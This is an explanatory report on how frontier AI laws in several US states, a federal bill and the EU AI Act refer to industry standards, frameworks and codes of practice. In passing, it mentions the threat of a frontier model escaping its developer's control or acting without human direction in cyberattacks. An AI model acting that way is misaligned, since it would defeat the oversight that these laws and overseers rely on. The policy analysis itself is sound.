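# Writing Industry Standards into Frontier AI Law

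## How a privately written standard becomes law

Governments regulate many products, including toys, medicines, batteries and playground surfaces, by referring to technical standards that private committees write. The lawmaker sets the aim and takes the technical detail from people who know the technology, many of whom work for the firms that will have to comply. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union now use the same method for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their laws tell developers to follow, or at least address, standards, codes and "best practices" that the developers help write. Such a law may require a good deal of a firm or almost nothing, depending on how the document used to judge its conduct was produced and how much force the law gives that document.

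The laws call these systems frontier models. Most define them by the amount of computing used in training, usually more than 10^26 operations, which only a few companies can afford. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the danger that a frontier model will contribute to dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or to something like a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Lawmakers have in mind a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a major cyberattack without human direction, or escapes its developer's control. Standards for these risks are hard to write because a committee normally relies on what its members have learned from experience, and nobody has much experience of such harms.

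### What a standard is and how a committee writes one

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes standards as agreed ways of doing something. A technical standard may specify the shape of a plug, the format of a file or the procedure for a safety test. A management standard sets out how an organisation should run itself, including who signs off on a risk and what records it keeps. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a management standard. It is the AI standard that American legislators most often cite by name alongside a federal framework. A firm can meet a management standard by having the right processes, whatever results they produce.

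Writing a standard, from proposal to publication, usually takes years and follows a fairly regular course. A firm, a trade group or a government agency proposes a topic. If the standards body accepts it, a committee of volunteers takes it on. Their employers usually pay for their time, so large firms can afford to contribute more of it than small firms or charities can. A working group prepares a draft and circulates it for comment, often through several versions. The committee then votes. A member who votes against normally gives reasons, which the committee must consider but need not accept. A large change to the text can mean another ballot. After the vote and any appeal, the body publishes the standard and often sells it. Every few years the committee reviews the text and confirms, revises or withdraws it.

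Some standards bodies are consortia made up mostly of companies, as Mueller and Yoo point out, while others include academics and civil society. Each has its own rules on voting, agendas and patents. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership and does most of its work on open mailing lists. A product can also become a standard through the market, without a committee, as Nvidia's CUDA software did when it was almost indispensable for training advanced models. On Mueller and Yoo's account, firms are free to ignore what any of these bodies publish. Once a law cites a standard, firms have less freedom to ignore it, or none.

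### Why American agencies use private standards

Congress made private standards the default. Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, enacted in March 1996, requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus standards bodies to carry out their policies. The section appears as a note in the U.S. Code (2011). An agency may decline to use a consensus standard that would be inconsistent with the law or "otherwise impractical", but its head must then send an explanation to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

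OMB's instructions on the Act are in Circular A-119. The current revision (OMB 2016) gives the reasons for the policy: it saves the government the cost of writing its own standards, lightens the burden on firms, and gives agencies the benefit of private expertise. Trade treaties also encourage the policy by committing the United States to base its technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, gives similar reasons in Recommendation 2011-5, published in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012). That recommendation covers incorporation by reference, which means giving an outside document legal force by citing it instead of copying it out. The Conference adds that the practice keeps the federal rulebook much shorter.

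Not every industry document qualifies. Under the Circular a voluntary consensus standard has to come out of a process with five features:

- openness, so that interested parties can take part without discrimination and can see how the work proceeds;
- balance, with a broad range of parties involved and no single interest dominating the decisions;
- due process, including notice of meetings, time to study drafts, access to other participants' objections and a fair way of resolving conflicts;
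- an impartial appeal on procedural matters;
- consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

All five requirements concern procedure, so a committee could satisfy them and still publish a standard that is too lax. OMB addresses that danger separately. Agencies keep their authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they are supposed to consider the level of protection a standard provides before using it. They should also prefer performance standards, which state a required result, to prescriptive ones, which state a method. "Impractical" is a broad term, covering a standard that would be inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another.

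Agencies sometimes use their own standards instead of private consensus standards. The *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) collects their explanations. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator of household goods, wrote its own rules for bunk beds because it wanted more protection against children becoming trapped than the private standard gave. It rejected another private standard, on lead in candle wicks, as technically unsound. In fiscal year 2024, agencies other than the Defense Department and NASA, which report differently, were using 83 government standards in place of consensus ones. That is few compared with the thousands of regulations that incorporate outside standards, which suggests that agencies seldom reject a consensus standard outright. But agencies count their own cases, so the figure doesn't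 show how often they should have rejected one.

The Circular's safeguards bind federal agencies but not Congress, the courts or the states, and much of the American legislation on frontier models comes from state legislatures. A state legislator who writes "industry best practices" into a bill does not have to check whether they came from a balanced process, or from any process at all. A best practice may be only what several large developers already do.

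### Four legal forms, and who has to prove what

When a law refers to a standard, the wording of the reference determines the standard's legal effect. The differences between wordings are clearest in what each side must prove in court.

In the strongest approach, the law names a standard and makes it compulsory. Small round batteries can kill a child who swallows one, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission requires consumer products that contain them to meet UL 4200A, a standard from the private body Underwriters Laboratories. Congress had also demanded warnings on the packaging of the batteries themselves. According to the Commission's account in the collection by Reczek, staff reviewed fourteen existing documents, some of them Australian, found none that met this demand on its own, and wrote the labelling rule themselves. When the agency enforces a named mandatory standard, it has to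 prove that the product falls short of the standard, but not that the product is dangerous. The manufacturer gains nothing by showing that a different design is just as safe.

Under a presumption of conformity, a firm that follows a given standard is presumed to comply with the law, though it remains free to comply in some other way. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of state AI laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of a Washington State bill, HB 2157. Under the bill, a developer or deployer would count as complying with the statute if it followed ISO 42001 or the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. The European Union's harmonised standards work on the same principle. Normally, the firm must first prove that it followed the standard. The regulator, or whoever is suing, must then prove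 that the firm broke the law anyway.

A safe harbour protects a firm from liability if it follows a stated standard. Texas has enacted one for AI in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which gives a company an affirmative defence if it complies with the NIST framework or another recognised framework for managing AI risks. The state has to prove the violation, and the company has to raise the defence and prove that it followed the framework.

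Safe harbours rank below presumptions here because they put less pressure on a firm to adopt the standard, since a company that never breaks the underlying law never needs the defence. But a safe harbour can protect a firm more strongly than a presumption does. An opponent can rebut a presumption by showing that the standard was not good enough. That argument fails against a complete safe harbour because the legislature has already accepted the standard as sufficient, so it matters a great deal who wrote the standard.

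The soft reference is the weakest form, requiring companies to consider standards but not to meet any particular one. Montana requires companies that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers external standards, and California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how far they incorporate standards and "industry-consensus best practices". To win a case on such a clause alone, the state has to prove that the company did not consider the standards or did not publish what it should have. The quality of the standards and whether the company met them are irrelevant. Courts may still give the standards some legal weight because, as Fryc notes, judges have long admitted industry standards as evidence of what counts as reasonable care, even where no statute mentions them.

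How regulated firms influence the law depends on how binding its reference to a standard is. Where a standard is mandatory, firms must do what it says, so whoever controls the committee that writes it controls part of the law. A soft reference gives the committee far less power, but it also requires far less of firms. If the reference is to "best practices", firms can change what that term covers by changing what they do.

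### Which edition counts

A static reference incorporates one edition of a standard into law. If the standards committee publishes a new edition, the old one remains the law until the lawmaker acts. A dynamic reference incorporates the standard as the committee amends it, so each new edition becomes binding without a further decision by a public official.

Federal agencies may use only static references. *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), Part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits an incorporation to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The agency must give the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. To move to a newer edition, it must publish a notice and amend the Code.

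The rule means that an official has looked at the actual text before it binds anyone, but it also makes updates slow. Changing a regulation usually means publishing a proposal and taking public comments, and *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites agency estimates that run from six months to more than four years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put its own average at three and a half years. OMB asks agencies to review each incorporated standard every three to five years, or sooner if safety or technical change calls for it, but the agency still has to change the regulation after the review to update the standard.

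According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, some agencies get round the delay by declining to penalise firms that follow a newer edition of a standard, or by formally declaring that edition equivalent to the one in the regulation. This is sensible enough, but it brings back a little of what Part 51 rules out, since a committee's revision takes practical effect without a change in the law. In non-binding recommendations, the Conference urged agencies to publish the principles on which they make such decisions and to use a faster form of rulemaking for uncontroversial updates. It also recommended that Congress let anyone petition for a new edition, which the agency could then adopt after a single round of public comment.

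Congress is under no such restriction. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a "drug" to include any article recognised in the official United States Pharmacopoeia "or any supplement" to it. The Pharmacopoeia is a compendium of standards for the strength, quality and purity of medicines, published by a private organisation, USP. Van Arsdale and Frazier read the clause as directly incorporating future versions, so a new entry can change a product's legal status without action by Congress. USP's *Standards for Medicines* explains that a drug named in the compendium counts as misbranded unless it meets the compendium's packaging and labelling standards. Congress later did something similar for toys, ordering the Consumer Product Safety Commission to incorporate future revisions of a private safety standard into its rules.

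At least one judge has refused to read the drug definition literally. In *United States v. Article of Drug-Ova II* (1975), a case in the US District Court for the District of New Jersey, the FDA had seized several thousand home pregnancy tests and argued that they were unapproved drugs. Each kit held a bottle of hydrochloric acid and a bottle of sodium hydroxide, both listed in the compendia. The judge held that the definition "cannot be taken literally" because the compendia were private publications that changed from time to time, and giving every change the force of law might hand legislative power to a private group, which the Constitution does not allow. He therefore treated an entry, together with a label claiming compliance, as only prima facie evidence that something was a drug, enough to prevail if the other side offered nothing against it. The FDA still had the burden of persuading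 the court, and it lost.

That is a single trial court's reading, and the judge adopted it to avoid the constitutional question. Still, under his reading, a dynamic reference that Congress wrote as an unqualified definition has less force than an ordinary presumption of conformity.

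## What American frontier AI statutes and bills say about standards

Three states have enacted laws on frontier models: California, New York and Illinois. None of these laws names a private standard, so the question of which edition applies does not arise. Each law instead binds a developer to a document that the developer writes itself.

The laws call this document a frontier AI framework and define it as a set of written protocols for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. A company might use it to state which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, what results would concern it, and how it would respond. Only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must have one.

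At the start of December 2026, only California's law, SB 53, was in force. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments replacing its text in March 2026. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

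### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53*, 2025).

This is a very soft reference. A company could write that it looked at the existing standards, found them too general for catastrophic risk and decided to rely on its own methods. That would describe its approach, which is arguably all the clause requires. If the company left the subject out, its framework would be defective and the state could sue. The Act doesn't define a national standard or a best practice, or specify who decides when an industry has reached consensus. So few companies train models of this size that a practice shared by three or four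 of them might count as consensus.

The same sentence of the Act also imposes a much stricter duty. The developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework, and a failure to comply can cost up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A company can therefore make a standard binding on itself by writing it into its framework. If the company promises there to follow ISO 42001, failing to do so violates state law. If it says only that it "draws on" ISO 42001, it takes on hardly any obligation, so that wording is clearly safer for the company. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

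Legally, the framework works like a mandatory standard. The state must prove that the company departed from the text, but not that anyone was in danger. However, the company wrote the text and may rewrite it. It must review the framework every year and, within thirty days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. It can weaken the framework without any official's approval. The test of a firm's conduct is therefore circular, because it comes from the conduct of that firm or its peers.

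California's legislature knowingly turned a voluntary industry practice into a duty. It found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The duty makes sense as a transparency measure, because outsiders can read what a company has promised and the Attorney General can hold the company to that promise until it publishes a new one. But the Act sets no minimum level of safety, and following a framework gives a company no immunity, because the Act leaves all other legal duties in place.

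Earlier drafts were stricter. One California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another describes a draft requirement, absent from the enacted text, for audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new field of AI auditing time to grow.

The Act's procedure for keeping up to date is narrow. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, taking into account, among other things, widely accepted national and international standards. The recommendations concern which companies the law covers, and only the legislature can act on them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible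 Innovation, makes this a main objection. It wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the result, including minimum safety measures drawn from the industry's existing commitments. The criticism is fair as far as the definitions go. The standards clause can't go out of date in the same way because it names no particular standard, but each company's framework can, and the Act leaves the company to update it.

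### New York and Illinois

New York's standards clause follows California's with two small changes. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" incorporating standards and best practices. The words "in detail" give the state an argument against a company that publishes a paragraph of boilerplate. The reference to standards is still soft, and as in California, the developer must comply with whatever framework it writes. A first violation can carry a penalty of $1 million and a later one $3 million.

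As first passed by the legislature, the RAISE Act required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to a 2025 description by Americans for Responsible Innovation. A court would have had to decide what was unreasonable, perhaps with industry standards as evidence. Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine quotes her, and the amendments brought the Act into line with California's law. The new text is more specific about what a company must publish, but it no longer contains a general test of whether a model is safe enough to release.

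Unlike California, New York gives a regulator broad power to make rules under the Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that this regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers, may consider additional "reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. That wording could support a rule making companies list the standards they follow and explain why they reject others, but it would less easily support a rule ordering them to meet a particular standard.

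Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's standards clause word for word. It also requires a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states does. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework provisions, including the duty to follow its own framework. The Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework is any good. A company that kept weak commitments could therefore get a better report than a more ambitious competitor that missed one of its targets.

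The audit duty also refers to outside norms, requiring auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial accounting, that phrase refers to an established body of professional rules. The Act doesn't say whose rules it means for AI safety or direct any agency to write them, so the requirement is mandatory but very few rules exist so far to give it content. While the bill was in committee, a representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said that without established national standards or certifications, private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations", the Daily Herald reported. TechNet was objecting to the audit duty, but its complaint also supports a firmer reference to standards. Until someone writes audit rules, the practices of the first few audit firms will probably become the generally accepted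 ones.

### Accepting federal requirements as equivalent

All three state laws let a developer meet some of its duties by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A state agency must first designate the document, and its rules on reporting critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, must be substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. The developer then declares that it will follow the document. From that point, the state treats the developer as complying to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and failing to meet them violates state law. The three clauses differ in scope.

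| State | Deadline for reporting an incident to the state | Must the agency designate a federal document? | What following that document can satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | No, it may do so by regulation | The incident-reporting section |
| New York | 72 hours | No, it may do so by regulation | The duty to report incidents, with copies to the state |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Yes, if one meets the conditions | The whole Act |

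Illinois attaches more conditions because its clause covers more duties. The federal document must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act and require independent audits under rules equivalent to the state's or stricter. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* takes the clause to cover frameworks, audits and incident reports. But the clause deems the developer compliant "with this Act", which also protects whistleblowers, and none of the listed conditions requires the federal document to protect them.

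These clauses are firmer than anything the three laws say about private standards. They also go further than a presumption of conformity, because a developer that meets the designated requirements has complied, and the state can't argue in court that those requirements were too weak. States can designate federal guidance documents, which do not normally bind anyone, and the guidance then becomes compulsory for any developer that opts into it. If the guidance included a requirement to meet a private standard for reporting incidents, that standard would become compulsory too. Apart from a company's own promises, this is the most likely way for an outside standard to gain legal force under the enacted laws, but it would take separate decisions by a federal agency, a state agency and the company.

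None of the clauses specifies whether a designation extends to later revisions of the federal document. California and New York direct their agencies to revoke a designation that no longer meets the conditions, and Illinois directs its agency to update its guidance. These provisions appear to create a dynamic reference under agency oversight.

As Morrison Foerster explains, the clauses are also meant to protect the state laws from legal challenge. A court may set aside a state law that conflicts with federal law, even if Congress has not expressly overridden it. A state law that accepts equivalent federal rules is less vulnerable to such a challenge. The clauses offer no protection if Congress expressly overrides the state laws.

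### Laws and bills that name a document

Some state AI laws outside the frontier field name specific documents. Texas gives a defence to companies that follow NIST's risk framework. That defence took effect in January 2026 and applies to AI systems generally. NIST's framework would make a poor safe harbour for frontier models. It describes how an organisation should manage risk but lets the organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a developer could follow it carefully and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

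SB 3444, a frontier AI bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026, proposed a safe harbour tied to European rules. Under the Illinois General Assembly's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also satisfy the publication condition through a suitable agreement with a federal agency, or by agreeing "to be bound by" the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The bill gives no date or edition for those requirements, so it could cover any that the EU adopted later. It also relies on the developer's agreement to be bound, whereas an ordinary safe harbour requires proof that the firm followed the standard. SB 315, which Illinois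 enacted five months later, contains no such safe harbour.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill borrows the states' framework duty and would create a federal rule-maker, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It puts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

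Section 4 requires every large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must include information on how the developer carries out the task of incorporating "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The federal clause omits the words "standards" and "consensus", which California's clause uses, so it can cover approaches and methods that no standards committee has adopted. However, "carries out" suggests that the developer does incorporate them, whereas California's "approaches" would let it explain why it doesn't. Taken alone, the federal clause is another soft reference to whatever the leading companies do.

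Section 3 also requires the Under Secretary to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment that set minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every item that section 4 lists. The Under Secretary must then review the regulations at least once a year and update them where necessary. This rulemaking duty is the clearest difference from the state laws, none of which orders an official to decide what a framework must contain beyond the statute's own list. Yearly reviews do not guarantee yearly updates, however, because changing the regulations requires public notice and comment, which can take years.

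The bill also leaves unclear whether developers must meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. Section 4 never mentions them, and its penalties, up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, apply to a developer that "violates this section". A company whose framework covered everything in section 4 but fell below the minimum could argue that it had not violated the section. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes section 4 frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, so the sponsors evidently meant them to be binding. A court might well agree, since minimum requirements that nobody had to meet would be pointless, but a cross-reference in section 4 would settle the question. How demanding the minimum must be is unclear too. The Under Secretary could require real safeguards, but regulations that only specified what information a framework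 must include might also satisfy the bill.

The bill sets no such floor for its annual audit. An outside auditor uses "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" to check whether a large developer has complied with its own framework. This wording is close to that of Illinois and has the same weakness. The Under Secretary may regulate the format of audit reports, but the bill doesn't direct anyone to specify how auditors should do the work.

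The very large developers face a further check, which does assess whether their safeguards are good enough. They must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, which reports at least every six months and judges whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

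Suppose a verifier estimates a model's anticipated benefits at $50 billion and finds a 1% chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the mitigation is acceptable. It would be acceptable even if the developer had refused to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance of disaster, because the test compares total benefits with total expected losses, not the cost of an additional safeguard with the losses it would prevent. The test also allows a more valuable model to carry more risk. And the definition doesn't specify whose benefits count, although the people who would suffer in a catastrophe may not be the ones who profit from the model.

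Still, this is the one test in any of these texts that doesn't depend on what developers usually do. But industry practice affects the measurements, because the verifier chooses its benchmarks and methods, and much of the evidence on a model's benefits will presumably come from the company selling it. The bill does give the government control here, since an applicant for a licence must submit its methods and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. Separate regulations set minimum requirements for the assessments, "taking into account" best practices, which is weaker than having to adopt them.

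The bill also requires applicants to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology. If technological change makes a verifier's methods obsolete for verifying acceptable mitigation, the Under Secretary must revoke its licence. A verifier could therefore lose its whole business by falling behind, whereas under a static reference the body that wrote an outdated standard loses nothing. But somebody has to notice that the methods are obsolete and act on it, and an official might be slow to find a verifier out of date if only two or three existed. The bill requires a yearly report to Congress on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

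Failing the test has indirect consequences. A developer that receives a bad report must describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that response is enough. The bill penalises developers for failing to hire a verifier, withholding access or misreporting, but no clause plainly penalises them for falling short of acceptable mitigation. It leaves the question of when corrective action is mandatory to regulations. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend work on the model or its use. A serious but less urgent shortfall could persist for some time.

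Section 9 would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at existing statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois, despite the word "new". If the clause worked as intended, the states' equivalence clauses would have almost no effect.

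### Who should set the floor

In September 2026, twenty organisations, among them Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to the leaders of the Senate, which was drafting its own framework. They asked that any federal law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. Citing whistleblower accounts and that summer's incidents with AI agents, they argued that outsiders can't tell whether companies follow best practices or even their own commitments. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and a federal floor that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act partly meets the requests on binding standards and audits but rejects the one for a federal floor.

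The letter doesn't explain how a government would write such standards when most of the expertise is inside the companies. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint for a federal law, tries to explain how. Developers would contribute information, but a regulator would set the minimum standards, because "input is different from authorship". The regulator would draw on companies' published commitments, independent research, government analysis and the findings of its own examiners. It would consider what companies have already shown to be feasible, but could require more. At each review, it could raise the minimum. It could also relax a technical requirement if safety science had improved, provided the change didn't reduce the margin of safety.

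That would partly break the circle, because companies could not lower the legal minimum by all weakening their practices together. But it would give a developer a reason to hesitate before demonstrating a stronger safeguard, because the regulator might make it compulsory. A developer that already had the safeguard might welcome a rule that forced its competitors to adopt it, though. A "margin of safety" would also be hard to measure when both the models and the tests change between reviews.

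The blueprint separates the question of whether a developer follows its framework from the question of whether the framework is adequate. Illinois's audit combines or omits these questions. Under the blueprint, private verifiers could help assess compliance once enough competent ones exist, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. The FRONTIER Act has licensed private verifiers judge adequacy first, while the government can approve their methods, order new assessments and revoke their licences. Much would then depend on whether the Under Secretary's staff knew enough to recognise a poor method when a verifier proposed one.

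## Standards and codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gave standards a much more definite role than the American states later did. Under the Act, private standards bodies write the technical standards, the European Commission (the EU's executive) checks them, and the law presumes that a company following them complies. This process has been slow even for the AI systems it was mainly designed for, and it has not yet produced a standard for frontier models. Developers of those models instead have a code of practice, which experts appointed by the Commission wrote in less than a year.

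### The European method

Since 1985 the EU has confined much of its product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. For example, it requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate level, but gives no figures. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or control a safety function in a medical device.

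The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a formal request listing the legal requirements a standard should cover. For AI, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text and puts it out for public comment. Commission officials attend its meetings and explain the law, but have no vote and do not draft the text. Each harmonised standard carries an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

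The Commission then assesses the finished text against a checklist that includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard has legal effect only once it is cited. The citation names a dated edition, so the reference is static. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a cited standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

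The Commission can veto a standard that falls short of the Act or of its own request, but it accepts that it may not otherwise interfere with the standard's technical content.

Article 40 of the Act creates the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the text of *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that follows a standard on data quality is therefore not presumed to meet the requirements on human oversight.

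Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following those specifications brings the same presumption, and a company that departs from them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, qualify this power. In the text reproduced by Springlex, an online copy of EU legislation, the Commission should consider whether a delay is due to a standard's technical complexity before it turns to common specifications. Complexity will often be the reason for a delay in AI, so the Commission has grounds for holding back in the cases where the power would be most useful.

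### Late standards and postponed duties

The European Commission sent its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. The request covered ten areas, and the standards were due by the end of April 2025. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reported in 2024 that the committee had often struggled to agree on which standards to write and what they should cover. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about "significant delays". The Commission replaced the request in 2025, partly to match the final Act and partly to set a new deadline, since the subject was "technically complex and novel".

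In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The Commission considered using the management standard ISO 42001, since an existing international standard might have saved time. It concluded that the standard was unsuitable for the Act's requirement of a quality management system, because the two differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people, so a company could manage risks to its objectives very well and still neglect harm to people. The Washington State bill described earlier would accept ISO 42001.

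The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. As that date approached, the Commission said it was concerned about delays to the standards but was not planning common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It proposed changing the dates instead. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the original proposal, under which the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards, common specifications or guidelines were available, and by a fixed date at the latest. Slow work by a standards committee could therefore have delayed these duties, and some committee members work for companies that might have welcomed a delay.

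Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, delays the duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI that forms part of regulated products. Its recitals attribute the postponement both to late standards and to the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. With fixed dates, companies gain nothing directly from delaying the standards, but they have now seen a legislature move a deadline once.

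The Omnibus also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time. This adds to the bodies' work while most of the original standards are still unfinished.

The Commission cited the first standard, EN 18286, on 14 October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the first request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the start of December it was apparently still the only one cited. It sets out how a provider of AI systems in any sector should organise its quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Companies are still waiting for cited standards on technical matters such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where the committee has to agree on what to measure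 and how.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process was opaque and dominated by large companies. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform identifies only the national body that appointed each expert. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. The Ombudsman also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Her finding covers the Commission's supervision. Even a careful official could more easily miss a weak clause without knowing whose employees had proposed it.

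### A separate route for general-purpose models

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

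The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the European regime covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

These duties are as general as those for high-risk systems, and there was no time to write standards before the duties took effect in August 2025. Article 56 therefore has the AI Office, a department of the Commission, encourage codes of practice. Providers may rely on such a code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is published. Publication could take a long time, because the Commission's 2025 request for standards covers only high-risk systems.

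| What a provider can follow | Who writes it | Legal effect | Available for general-purpose models in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | Presumption of conformity | No |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Presumption of conformity | No |
| Code of practice | Independent experts chosen by the AI Office | The provider may rely on it to show compliance | Yes |
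| The provider's own methods | The provider | None until the Commission assesses them | Yes |

A code has less legal force than a standard. The final text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56 to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking account of the opinion of a board of member states, and publishes its conclusion.

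### Who wrote the code and who signed it

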